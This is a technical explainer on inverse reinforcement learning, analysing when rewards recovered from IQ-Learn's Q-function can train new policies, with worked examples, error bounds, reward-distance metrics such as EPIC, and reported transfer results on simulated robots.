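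Kang describes a method that needs no dynamics model. It trains a second function to predict V(s′) from the current state and action, then subtracts the discounted prediction from Q. The regression averages out the noise on recorded state-action pairs. On other pairs, both the second function and the Q-network extrapolate, and nothing ensures that their errors will match.

### Values estimated through an actor

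With continuous actions, the policy network, or actor, is used to estimate the next state's value. If the actor has not found the best actions in that state, the estimate is too low and the recovered reward for entering the state is too high. Garg and colleagues trained the actor on states from the expert's data and from the learner's own experience. In other states, its choice of action is also an extrapolation.

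For example, let γ be 0.99 and the entropy bonus negligible. Every step along the expert's route earns a reward of 1, so states on the route are worth 100, and nothing off the route earns a reward. State L is one step off the route. From L, returning to the route is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, staying in place is worth 98.01, and moving one step further away is worth 97.03.

Suppose every Q-value is exact, but the actor never trained in L and chooses to wander. The estimated value of L is then 97.03 instead of 99. The recovered reward for staying in L is 98.01 − 0.99 × 97.03 = 1.95, while the true reward is 0. Staying there forever collects 195, compared with 100 for following the expert. Even with an exact Q-function, a 2% error in the value of one state makes it optimal to abandon the task under the recovered reward.

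### From reward errors to returns

A policy's return is its average reward under its occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. The gap between its recovered and true returns is therefore

J_recovered(π) − J_true(π) = E_π[Δr(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

where the average is over the occupancy of π. The same reward can thus be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another. For the expert, the average covers state-action pairs that the demonstrations constrain. For a policy that spends its time elsewhere, it covers pairs that they do not. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.05 per step shifts the return by 5.

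The identity also limits how much true return a retrained policy can lose. A policy π that is optimal for the recovered reward earns at least as much of it as the expert does. Any shortfall in its true return must therefore come from a difference in errors:

J_true(expert) − J_true(π) ≤ ( E_π[Δr] − E_expert[Δr] ) / (1 − γ)

An error that is the same everywhere adds nothing to this bound because it cancels out in the difference. In the example, the average error is 1.95 for a policy that goes to L and stays there, and 0 for the expert. The bound is therefore 195, while the actual loss is 100.

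Optimisation makes the first average in the bound large. The recovered reward is the true reward plus the error, and reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that makes this sum high. A fresh policy's early, nearly random actions soon take it to states where the recovered reward comes only from extrapolation. The policy learns to avoid those where the error is negative, which limits the error's further effect, but it learns to return to those where the error is positive. Errors that average zero across all states can therefore have a strongly positive average over the states where the policy ends up.

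*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem with another kind of learned reward in a small experiment. Reward networks were trained on comparisons between pieces of behaviour in a two-room environment, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The policy that trained alongside the reward mostly stayed there, so the data often covered the outer room poorly, and the networks assigned spuriously high rewards to it. Some policies newly trained on the learned rewards did much better than the original one, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. These networks predicted rewards directly, but a reward computed from a Q-function has the same weakness, and the subtraction used to compute it can magnify the errors.

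More optimisation gives a policy more chances to find errors in the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on rewards corrected with human-style feedback were near-optimal in all three environments (traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response). But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the reward learning had used. A retrained policy that performs well at one training length may therefore fail at a longer one.

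### Why the original policy can escape the same errors

While online IQ-Learn is running, an error that makes some region attractive draws the learner there, and the transitions it collects enter the replay buffer. In the continuous-control version, the squared penalty also covers those transitions, so it pulls an inflated reward there back towards zero. Retraining removes this correction, because the reward stays fixed however often the fresh policy exploits it.

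The buffer from an online run includes the learner's early, clumsy behaviour, so the final reward may be reasonable in some of the states that a fresh policy visits first. But the buffer contains the mistakes of only one learner, and a fresh policy with a different initialisation or training algorithm can make different ones.

In offline IQ-Learn, errors in the recovered reward don't mislead the original policy because its training never involves searching the environment for high recovered reward. The policy is the softmax of Q, or an actor trained to approximate it. Its good performance shows that Q ranks actions well in the states the policy visits, but doesn't test the reward in states that only a search would reach.

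### Errors that cancel along a trajectory

The pointwise bound can greatly overstate the harm, because many errors in V enter the reward as potential-based shaping. In state L, this time with an exact log-sum-exp and no actor, if all the Q-values are too low by 2, then V(L) is also too low by 2, and the recovered reward for entering L is 1.98 too high. But the reward for each further step spent in L is 0.02 too low, and the reward for the step that leaves L is 2 too low. Whether the agent leaves at once or stays forever, these later errors have a discounted total of −1.98, which exactly offsets the gain on entry.

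Applying the bound of (1 + γ)ε at every step would allow this error of 2 to change a return by up to 398. The return actually changes by −2 if the trajectory starts in L and by zero otherwise, whatever the agent does, so the error does not affect which policy is best.

Cancellation requires the value subtracted on entering a state to be the same one that underlies the Q-values of the next step. The sources of error differ in this respect:

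- An error shared by all the actions in a state cancels.
- An error in the ranking of actions remains, since it changes the learned policy's log-probabilities.
- The noise from a single sampled next state cancels over a full trajectory. An agent that reaches the state worth 110 has just received a reward of −8.9, but it continues from a state whose Q-values are correspondingly higher. The noise can still slow down learning from individual steps.
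- The actor's shortfall does not cancel. In the original example, the reward formula subtracts 97.03 for entering L, while the Q-values of the next step reflect a state worth 99. The agent keeps the difference on every visit.
- The bias from a wrong model of the dynamics does not cancel either, because the model averages over next states that the agent does not actually reach at those rates.

The numerical size of a reward error is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examines reward networks trained to predict the true reward on an expert's transitions in simple grid environments. Adding a second goal block distorted one network's outputs, yet the reward still produced a good policy. In another altered environment, the learned reward favoured going to an object that destroys the goal, a behaviour that would earn a true return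 of zero.

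## What policy should retraining produce in theory?

Exact retraining returns the learned policy in every state, however wrong Q is outside the demonstrations. Retraining is exact if it computes the reward from Q by the formula alone, keeps the discount factor and entropy bonus that defined Q, and optimises until no policy can do better. Errors in Q can therefore make a new policy worse than the learned one only when retraining doesn't meet all of these conditions.

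### Why the learned policy comes back

Take any bounded Q-function and compute the reward r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], where V is the log-sum-exp of Q. Moving the last term to the other side gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

This is the soft Bellman equation for the reward r, so Q solves it by construction. If another function also solved it, retraining might find that function instead.

No other bounded function solves the equation. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two bounded solutions, and let d be the largest gap between them at any state-action pair. Raising every Q-value in a state by d raises the log-sum-exp by exactly d, so the two soft values differ by at most d in any state. The right-hand side of the equation has the same reward for both solutions and discounts the soft values by γ, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most γd. Each solution equals its own right-hand side, so d is at most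 γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero.

*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) writes out this contraction argument, and *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the contraction for any bounded reward. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that the solution to the equation gives the highest return plus entropy that any policy can reach. The softmax policy, which is the learned policy, attains this maximum.

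Garg and colleagues state the result in two lemmas, which they needed to show that searching over Q solves the original problem of searching over rewards and policies. The same result also follows from Cao and colleagues' theorem that a policy and a soft value together determine exactly one reward.

The proof does not use the demonstrations, so retraining on the reward recovered from an untrained Q-network with random weights would also reproduce that network's softmax policy. Successful retraining is therefore evidence that the reward was computed and optimised correctly, but not that it reflects what the expert wanted. If Q overestimates an action and ranks it above a better one, the learned policy already prefers the worse action, and exact retraining reproduces that preference.

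### The example with the unvisited state

In the example with states S, G and X, every demonstration goes right from S to G, and the value of X is a guess. With V(X) = −10, the recovered reward is 1 for going right, 6 for going left and −1.69 for each step in X. The reward of 6 appears to favor leaving the expert's route.

Despite the reward of 6 for going left, exact retraining produces a policy that usually goes right. Each step in X brings a reward of −1.69 plus 0.69 of entropy from choosing evenly between two actions, a total of −1. Repeated forever with γ = 0.9, this is worth −10, so going left is worth 6 + 0.9 × (−10) = −3. Going right is worth 1. These are the Q-values from which the reward was computed, so the new policy goes right 98% of the time, as the learned policy did. If V(X) is +10 instead, the reward for going left is −12 and the later steps are worth +10, so going left is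 still worth −12 + 0.9 × 10 = −3.

### What other policies earn

A short calculation shows how much any other policy loses. At each step, a fresh policy π collects r(s,a) − log π(a|s), the reward plus its entropy bonus. Writing π_Q for the learned policy and substituting the log-probability form of the reward turns this into

V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + log π_Q(a|s) − log π(a|s)

The value terms cancel along the trajectory, except for the first. The two log-probabilities average to −K(s), where K(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fresh and learned policies' action probabilities in s. The fresh policy's total is therefore

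J(π) = V(s₀) − E_π[ K(s₀) + γK(s₁) + γ²K(s₂) + … ]

K is never negative and is zero only where the two policies agree. The total is highest when the fresh policy matches the learned one in every state it reaches.

If the reward were only log π_Q(a|s), the formula would be the same without the constant V(s₀). Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this simpler reward, which is the optimal policy's advantage function (the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state). They called it heavily entangled because an action's reward depends on how it compares with what the optimal policy would have done in the training environment. For exact retraining in that environment, the recovered reward is no better than the simpler one.

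### When the environment changes

One reason to recover a reward is to find good behaviour under new dynamics. The behaviour a new policy learns under those dynamics depends on which form of the reward it is trained on.

The transition form, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), subtracts the value of the next state that actually occurs. The agent reaches a different s′ in a new environment, but the values still cancel along the trajectory. The formula for J(π) therefore still holds, with the average now taken over the new environment's trajectories. This makes the old policy optimal under every dynamics, so retraining does not adapt it to the new environment. The same result follows from the shaping theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, because the transition form is log π_Q(a|s) plus a shaping term that remains valid for any next state.

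The state-action form behaves differently if someone computes it under the old dynamics and then carries it over. It subtracts the value of the states to which an action used to lead. In the new environment, this leaves an extra reward at each step:

γ ( E_new[V(s′)] − E_old[V(s′)] )

The retrained policy now balances copying the old policy against reaching states with a higher V than the same action led to before. This adaptation is sensible if V reflects the expert's goals, but arbitrary where no demonstration constrains V.

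Suppose we swap the two exits from S, so that right leads to X and left leads to G. To reach G, an agent should now go left. The table shows the value of each action when the reward is recovered using the old dynamics.

| V(X) | Value of going right, to X | Value of going left, to G | Preferred action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | Right |
| −10 | −8 | 6 | Left |
| +10 | 10 | −12 | Right |

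The agent adapts only if V(X) is below about −2.2, and the demonstrations contain no information about V(X). With the transition form, the values are 1 and −3 in every row, so the agent goes right, into X, 98% of the time.

Visits to X would not by themselves determine how strongly the agent adapts, which would also depend on IQ-Learn's squared penalty, which favors small rewards. If the expert had sometimes gone left and then chosen evenly in X, the penalty would have set V(X) to −2.31. Going left in the new environment would then be worth −0.92 and going right −1.08, so the fresh policy would choose left about 54% of the time.

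Fu and colleagues show more generally that a state-action reward containing shaping under one deterministic environment is no longer a shaped version of the true reward once the transitions change. They also prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state too. IQ-Learn's usual reward also depends on the action, so it does not meet this condition.

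Observing the expert in a second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues proved that fully knowing an expert's policies under two sufficiently different dynamics, or two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the example, when the exits are swapped, the log-odds of going right are 4 + 1.8V(X). If the expert then went left 90% of the time, we could infer that V(X) is about −3.4.

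Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat transfer as a statistical problem. They prove that the soft Bellman equation of the new environment has exactly one solution once the reward's average in each state under a chosen policy is fixed. Estimating the reward first and then solving the new problem carries errors in the reward estimate directly into the solution. Solving the equations for both stages together removes this effect to first order, so small errors in the reward estimate matter much less.

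Their error bound for the joint method assumes that the original data cover the state-action pairs that the best policy in the new environment visits. The example doesn't meet this condition, because once the exits are swapped, an agent heading for G must go left in S, and none of the demonstrations go left there.

### Where practice departs from the identity

Retraining in practice can break the cancellation behind J(π), even in the original environment. Most of the common departures from the assumptions behind it add a leftover reward at each step. The fresh policy then maximises the discounted sum of these leftover rewards minus the discounted sum of the K terms, so it differs from the learned policy wherever the leftover rewards are large enough.

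| Departure | Leftover reward at each step |
| --- | --- |
| A separate network predicts the reward | The network's error, e(s,a) |
| Retraining uses discount γ′ in place of γ | (γ′ − γ) V(s′) |
| Retraining multiplies entropy by τ′ in place of τ | (τ′ − τ) times the fresh policy's entropy in s |
| The episode ends in s′, which then counts as worth 0 | −γ V(s′), on the last step only |
| An actor's value replaced the log-sum-exp | γ times the actor's divergence from the softmax of Q in s′ |

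A separate reward network trained on the rewards computed from Q fits each reward individually, and nothing makes its errors cancel along a trajectory. In the example, the demonstrations supply a single reward, 1 for going right from S. A network that outputs 1 everywhere fits it perfectly. But an agent in X then collects 1 plus 0.69 of entropy at every step, which is worth 16.9, so going left from S is worth 16.2 and going right only 1. The Q-function ranked left far below right, but the network's training data didn't include the Q-values that held this information.

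Clipping the rewards to between −1 and 1 can cause the same reversal. With V(X) = +10, the reward for going left is −12, and each later step in X gives a reward of 0.31 plus entropy. Clipping changes the −12 to −1 but leaves the later rewards unchanged, so the value of going left rises from −3 to 8.

**A different discount factor.** With the original discount, the level of V(X) had no effect on the choice in S. If retraining uses 0.95 instead of 0.9, steps in X count for twice as much in total, but the reward for entering X still reflects the old discount. Going left is then worth −3 + V(X), so the new policy strongly prefers left when V(X) is +10 and strongly avoids it when V(X) is −10. The effect can also be large in ordinary tasks. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 0.5 per step around states worth 100, where the true reward may be only 1.

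Retraining with a different entropy bonus, or none, can produce a different policy. With a bonus scaled by τ, the soft value is τ log Σ exp(Q/τ) and the learned policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ). Retraining has to use the same τ to reproduce that policy. Garg and colleagues used values as low as 0.0001 for Atari games. Suppose two actions both end the episode and their Q-values differ by 0.05. At τ = 0.01, the learned policy takes the better action 99.3% of the time. A new policy retrained with τ = 1 takes it only 51% of the time, because the reward difference is tiny compared with the bonus.

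Retraining with no entropy bonus causes a different error. The recovered reward subtracts the full soft value of the next state, including the entropy bonus expected there, but an ordinary reward maximiser never receives that bonus. Suppose an agent chooses between a narrow state with one action and a wide state with ten. Every action in either state ends the episode and has a Q-value of 0. Choosing wide has a Q-value of 1 and choosing narrow has a Q-value of 0, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. The learned policy picks wide 73% of the time. The soft value of the wide state is log 10, or 2.3, so the recovered reward for entering it is 1 − 2.07 = −1.07, compared with 0 for the narrow state. An agent retrained on these rewards without an entropy bonus therefore always picks narrow.

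Greedy retraining can reverse a preference between two actions only if their soft Q-values differ by less than τγ log k / (1 − γ), where k is the number of discrete actions. This is because the entropy bonus adds at most τ log k per step, so removing it lowers any Q-value by at most that bound. *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021) gives a bound of the same form for the gap between soft and ordinary values. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is 137 at τ = 1 and 1.4 at τ = 0.01, so IQ-Learn's small entropy bonuses make greedy retraining much safer.

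Suppose V(X) is −10 and the environment used for retraining ends the episode when the agent enters X. The agent receives 6 for going left and nothing afterwards, so going left is worth 6 and the new policy does it 99% of the time. Retraining reverses the learned policy's preference in this way for any V(X) below about −4.4. The error comes from subtracting γV(X) when computing the reward but then counting X as worth 0 in training. Dropping the subtraction for transitions that end the episode would make the reward for going left −3 and restore the learned policy. Cao and colleagues impose the same condition in their finite-horizon theorem, which requires the value function to equal the known final reward at the last step.

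Both calculations must give the end state the same value, but that value doesn't have to be 0. Al-Hafez and colleagues argue that a value of zero can bias an agent towards ending episodes or prolonging them. Their LS-IQ method treats an end state as a place where the agent stays forever and receives a fixed reward at each step. At a standard setting, this reward is −1 for end states that the learner reaches, so their value is −100 when γ = 0.99. The Q-value of a crash is then −100, but the reward recovered for the crash is only −1, because the other −99 comes from the steps that follow. If retraining stops the episode at the crash and adds nothing, the total penalty is 1 instead of 100.

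Time limits raise the same issue when the learning algorithm treats a cut-off as a real ending. For an episode of T steps, the leftover term is then −γ^T V(s_T), which favours finishing in a low-value state. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T falls from 0.37 after 100 steps to 0.00004 after 1,000.

**An actor that differs from the softmax of Q.** With continuous actions, the reward formula subtracts the actor's value V^π instead of V. Garg and colleagues' lemma for a fixed policy shows that Q is then the actor's own value function under the recovered reward, which in general isn't the optimal one. The softmax of a policy's value function does at least as well as the policy itself, a result that *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) also relies on. Exact retraining therefore improves on the actor, but only as measured by the recovered reward.

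Such an improvement can be a mistake. Suppose the actor never trained in X and always takes the same one of the two equally good actions there. Its divergence in X is log 2, so with a full entropy bonus, the recovered reward for every transition into X is 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62 too high. An agent that stays in X collects this excess at every step, which raises the value of going left from −3 to 3.2, above the value of 1 for going right, whatever V(X) is. Scaling the bonus by 0.01 would shrink this error a hundredfold, but wouldn't help if the actor chose an action with a much lower Q-value.

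One version of LS-IQ deliberately trains its policy to maximise more than the recovered reward. Its penalty covers the learner's own transitions, so the correct policy update includes a bonus for squared rewards, which Al-Hafez and colleagues estimate with an additional network. Retraining on the recovered reward alone would therefore lead to a different policy. The difference may be small in practice, since Al-Hafez and colleagues found that the additional networks had little effect on imitation scores.

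### Training that stops too early

Even when every reward is exact, a policy trained from scratch has to learn how the rewards offset one another. With V(X) = −10, going left gives a reward of 6 immediately, while the losses that offset it arrive one step at a time. A learner that starts by valuing X at zero therefore values going left at 6. Each full update of X moves its estimated value a tenth of the way towards −10, and going right has the higher estimated value only after eight updates. With the same Q-values and γ = 0.99, the reward for going left is 6.9, and the switch takes 91 updates.

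These idealised updates use the exact rewards and transitions. A learning algorithm that works from samples also has to visit X often enough to estimate what happens there. Until it has, going left looks better in its data. A high guess for V(X) causes less trouble in this example, because the agent receives a penalty of 12 on entering X and quickly learns to stay away.

A fresh policy can earn good returns without matching the learned one everywhere, because the formula for J(π) weights the divergence at each state by how often the fresh policy visits it. If a state accounts for 0.01 of the discounted visits in that sum, a divergence of 10 there lowers the total by only 0.1. Yet a divergence that large means the fresh policy takes actions the learned one would almost never choose, which matters if the agent later starts from such a state.

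Researchers can tell incomplete optimisation from leftover rewards without knowing the true reward. They can run the learned and fresh policies in the retraining environment and compare their total recovered reward plus entropy bonus, using the same discount and bonus as in retraining. If the learned policy scores higher, training has not found the best policy for that reward. If the fresh policy scores reliably higher, the identity does not hold somewhere, because under exact conditions no policy can score higher than the learned one.

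## Does a high correlation with the true reward show that the reward is usable?

A high correlation shows only that the recovered reward tracks the true one on the behaviour researchers scored, and a newly trained policy may behave quite differently. In simulated tasks the true reward is known, so researchers can compute both rewards on the same behaviour and correlate them. The correlation depends on whose behaviour they score and on whether they compare single steps or whole episodes.

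### The evidence offered for IQ-Learn

Garg and colleagues reported the correlation of 0.99 for Hopper, the one-legged robot. They trained IQ-Learn on 10 demonstrations, added up the recovered rewards in each episode, and compared these totals with the environment's own. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points on a scatter plot lie exactly on a rising straight line. GAIL scored 0.90 on the same comparison, and SQIL, which trains on a fixed reward of 1 for expert transitions and 0 for the learner's, scored 0.72. Garg and colleagues concluded that their rewards were almost linear in the true ones and could therefore be used for inverse reinforcement learning.

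Other reported correlations with the true reward were 0.99 for CartPole, 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the Atari game Pong. The Pong policy scored 19, against 21 for the expert, so IQ-Learn can imitate well even when its recovered reward correlates only loosely with the true one.

The paper's appendix does not identify the policy that produced the scored Hopper episodes, and the choice of policy affects the correlation. IQ-Learn's trained policy averaged 3,529 on Hopper with a reported spread of 15, so its own episodes would barely differ in true return. Episodes from weaker policies would differ far more, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The most informative episodes for judging retraining would come from a policy optimised on the recovered reward, because optimisation pushes the policy towards the reward's errors.

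Garg and colleagues' other evidence comes from small gridworlds. In a tabular one, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, more than three times as fast. They compared the two sets of rewards only in pictures, without a numerical distance. Agreement between two methods that infer rewards from demonstrations is weaker evidence than agreement with the true reward, since both methods could be wrong in the same places. In a second gridworld, a small network learned from 30 demonstrations. The agent started each episode in a random state, which spreads the demonstrations over the grid and leaves fewer states outside them for a newly trained policy to reach.

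### What an episode total measures

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the recovered rewards Q(s,a) − γV(s′) is

Σ γ^t r_t = V(s₀) + Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) − γ^T V(s_T)

where π is the learned policy. The last term is zero if the episode ends in a state with value 0, and it is usually small in a long episode. The total is then the value of the starting state plus the discounted log-likelihood of the actions under the learned policy. If every episode starts in the same state, a high correlation means that episodes in which the agent acted more like the learned policy also earned more true reward. We would expect this of any policy that imitates a good expert.

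In Hopper, an actor's value replaces V. This adds the actor's divergence from the softmax policy in each state to that state's log-probability in the sum, but the values still cancel.

Because of this cancellation, the discounted total barely depends on the values along the way. In the example with states S, G and X, the reward for going left was −3, 6 or −12, depending on the guess for V(X), but an endless episode that goes left has a total of −9.24 in all three cases. If retraining used a different discount factor, the total would depend on the guess, and one could not have predicted this from the correlation.

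Benchmark scores are usually undiscounted, but Garg and colleagues did not specify whether they discounted their totals. Without discounting, each state between the first and the last adds (1 − γ)V(s) to the recovered total, which gives long episodes through high-value states a high total. The true return in Hopper also grows with episode length, because the robot earns a reward for every step it stays upright, plus more for moving forward, and the episode ends when it falls.

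IQ-Learn's correlation of 0.99 on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because differences in episode length alone could produce it. As a rough calculation, suppose episodes last between 100 and 1,000 steps, with every length equally likely. Suppose also that the average true reward per step is 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between episodes that is unrelated to length. A reward of 1 for every step, whatever the robot does, would then have a correlation of 0.99 with the true return. A robot trained on it would learn to stay upright but would have no incentive to move. IQ-Learn's reward is probably better than this, and the lower scores of GAIL and SQIL show that a high correlation was not automatic.

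A correlation also cannot detect errors in places that no scored episode reached. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this in PointMaze, a task in which an agent has to get round a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near a single state far from the usual route, where it is larger than at the goal.

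The reported distances translate into an episode correlation between Mirage and the true reward of 1.00 on the expert's episodes and 0.998 on episodes of random actions. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. Another reward, learned from comparisons between trajectories, had a correlation of only 0.74 on the expert's episodes, but its policies reached −5.6. Choosing between these two learned rewards by their correlation on expert episodes would therefore have favored the reward that produced worse policies.

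Mirage is artificial, and nobody has shown that IQ-Learn's Hopper reward contains anything like it. But a Q-network that extrapolates could produce a single region of inflated reward far from the data.

### Comparing single steps

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* reports much lower correlations for IQ-Learn. It compares recovered and true rewards on individual state-action samples, using the same samples for nine methods. It gives the Pearson correlation and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings of the samples. The table shows both correlations for IQ-Learn and the paper's own method, LFIRL.

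| Task | Demonstrations | IQ-Learn (Pearson / Spearman) | LFIRL (Pearson / Spearman) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointMaze, U-shaped | 2,000 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.91 |
| PointMaze, medium | 2,000 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.82 |
| PointMaze, large | 2,000 | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.87 |
| Franka Kitchen (robot arm) | 19 | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.81 |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 200 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.81 |
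| Adroit Pen (robot hand) | 200 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.85 |

IQ-Learn's averages were the second lowest of the nine. The developers of a competing method ran these comparisons, and none of the six tasks appears in Garg and colleagues' list. The paper also does not state where the samples came from. If they came from the demonstrations, IQ-Learn's reward fits poorly even where it has data, but if they came from a wider range of behaviour, part of the shortfall could be extrapolation error.

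The two sets of results are compatible because errors on single steps can average out over an episode. Suppose the true reward in the imaginary Hopper episodes varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, and the recovered reward is the true reward plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.6. The correlation between the two is then 0.53 on single steps, the same as IQ-Learn's average in the table, and above 0.99 on episode totals. Real errors are rarely independent, so this example shows only that one reward could produce both figures.

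A usable reward can also have a low correlation with the true reward on single steps, because it may be a shaped version of the true one. In the example, suppose the version with V(X) = 0 is the true reward. If the four state-action pairs are weighted equally, its correlation is 0.90 with the version with V(X) = +10 and −0.65 with the version with V(X) = −10, although all three are equally good for exact retraining.

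Shaping leaves the correlation between episode totals unchanged only if all episodes start in the same state and, when they are short, also end in the same state. Gleave and colleagues proved that when starting states vary, shaping can give this correlation any value. In one of their tasks, an agent moved along a line towards the origin from random positions, and the correlation between two rewards that differed only by shaping was about 0.37.

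### Distances that ignore shaping

Gleave and colleagues' alternative was a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first puts each reward into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. For a reward R, the standard form is

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. Shaping that lowers the reward for leaving s also lowers the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the change cancels. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes constant shifts. EPIC then correlates the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts the correlation ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement, and multiplying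 a reward by a positive number has no effect on it.

Putting IQ-Learn's transition reward into this formula shows what EPIC would compare. Writing Q̄(s) for the average Q-value over random actions in s, the standard form becomes

C(s,a,s′) = [ Q(s,a) − Q̄(s) ] − γ [ V(s′) − Q̄(s′) ] + constant

Adding the free number to every Q-value in a state leaves both brackets unchanged, so the three versions of the example are at distance 0 from one another. EPIC still measures differences between actions. If one Q-function gave the two actions in X equal values and another gave them 10 and −10, the EPIC distance would reflect the difference, provided that the coverage distribution included X.

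Unlike a plain correlation, a small EPIC distance comes with a guarantee about policies. Gleave and colleagues proved that the true return lost by optimising reward B instead of reward A is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ measures the size of reward A. K measures coverage. At every time step, the optimal policies for both rewards may make any given transition at most K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The guarantee is loose, since even with K = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 16 times the size of the reward. More importantly for retraining, K has to cover the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward. If that policy goes somewhere the coverage distribution never does, no finite K exists and the bound says nothing about it.

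Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward depended heavily on the choice of distribution. It was 0.00005 on the expert's transitions, 0.017 on those of random actions, and 0.40 on a mixture of the two. The mixture revealed the difference because its trajectories often went round the wall, as the expert's do, and then strayed from the goal. For the rewards that Gleave and colleagues learned from data, the distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and the ranking of the rewards never changed. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and point out that any black-box test of a reward, including training a policy on it, is predictive only for transitions that occur in the test.

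*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that computing the standard form with broad coverage means evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. For IQ-Learn, Q̄ averages over actions the expert may never have taken, so extrapolated Q-values affect the standard form even of transitions in the demonstrations. In tabular offline training, the Q-values of untaken actions depend on when training stopped, so the EPIC distance would too.

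That paper's distance, DARD, uses transitions that are closer to physically possible ones. According to Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, DARD is still highly sensitive to transitions missing from the sample. They give the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, though an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard form so that it tolerates such gaps better. In their experiments, rewards from the same agent were closer together under SRRD than under earlier distances, and rewards from different agents were farther apart. SRRD helps to compare rewards on the available transitions, but it can't supply the true reward of an unsampled transition.

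EPIC gives only an upper bound on the loss, so a large distance does not prove that a reward is bad. *STARC* introduced a family of distances that bound the worst-case loss from both above and below. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that these distances rely on value functions. In large environments a network has to approximate the values, which takes about as much computation as the policy training that such distances were meant to avoid. This approximation would also add a second set of fitted values to a comparison meant to check the first set.

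Coverage is easier to measure than any of these distances, at least in a small finite environment. EconIRL, a software package that includes IQ-Learn, reports the fraction of states and state-action pairs that the expert visited. According to its IQ-Learn page, the reward should be interpreted only if state coverage is complete and state-action coverage is at least 95%. In EconIRL's *Simulation Study*, a test case with one observed state-action pair out of six fails this check even when every other measure is set to pass.

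Passing the check is not sufficient either. With full coverage of 21 states and 160,000 observations, IQ-Learn's policy was close to the true one, but its reward had a normalised error of 0.38, above the limit of 0.1. The policy still lost little when the developers changed the rewards, changed the transitions or removed an action. EconIRL therefore does not treat such low losses as sufficient evidence that the reward is right.

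## What have retraining experiments reported?

Published results on retraining with soft-Q rewards are mixed. IQ-Learn's reward failed when researchers used it to train a damaged robot. LFIRL is a newer method that also computes its reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s′), and new policies trained on that reward appear to have earned most of the expert's return on three simulated robots. Neither result shows how well IQ-Learn's reward would train a new policy in its original environment, which is the simplest case.

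### A reward moved to a damaged ant

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* used a test that Fu and colleagues designed in 2017. A method learns a reward from an expert that controls Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A policy then has to learn from that reward how to make a copy of the robot walk with two of its legs disabled.

The paper's own method, ML-IRL, trains an explicit reward network. Each round, it improves the policy slightly, then adjusts the network to raise rewards along expert trajectories and lower them along the learner's. In the ant test, the network received only the state. A reward that ignores actions should depend less on how a particular body turns actions into movement.

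ML-IRL's developers ran the test in two ways, giving each method a single demonstration from the normal ant. For reward transfer, the method learned a reward on the normal ant, and the developers then used that reward to train a policy on the disabled ant. For data transfer, the method ran on the disabled ant from the start while imitating the normal ant's demonstration, so its reward could keep changing. The table gives the true returns.

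| Method | Reward transfer | Data transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| Training on the true reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

AIRL is Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, and f-IRL learns a state-only reward by matching the states the expert visits. On the disabled ant, ML-IRL's reward recovered 59% of the available return, while IQ-Learn's recovered none.

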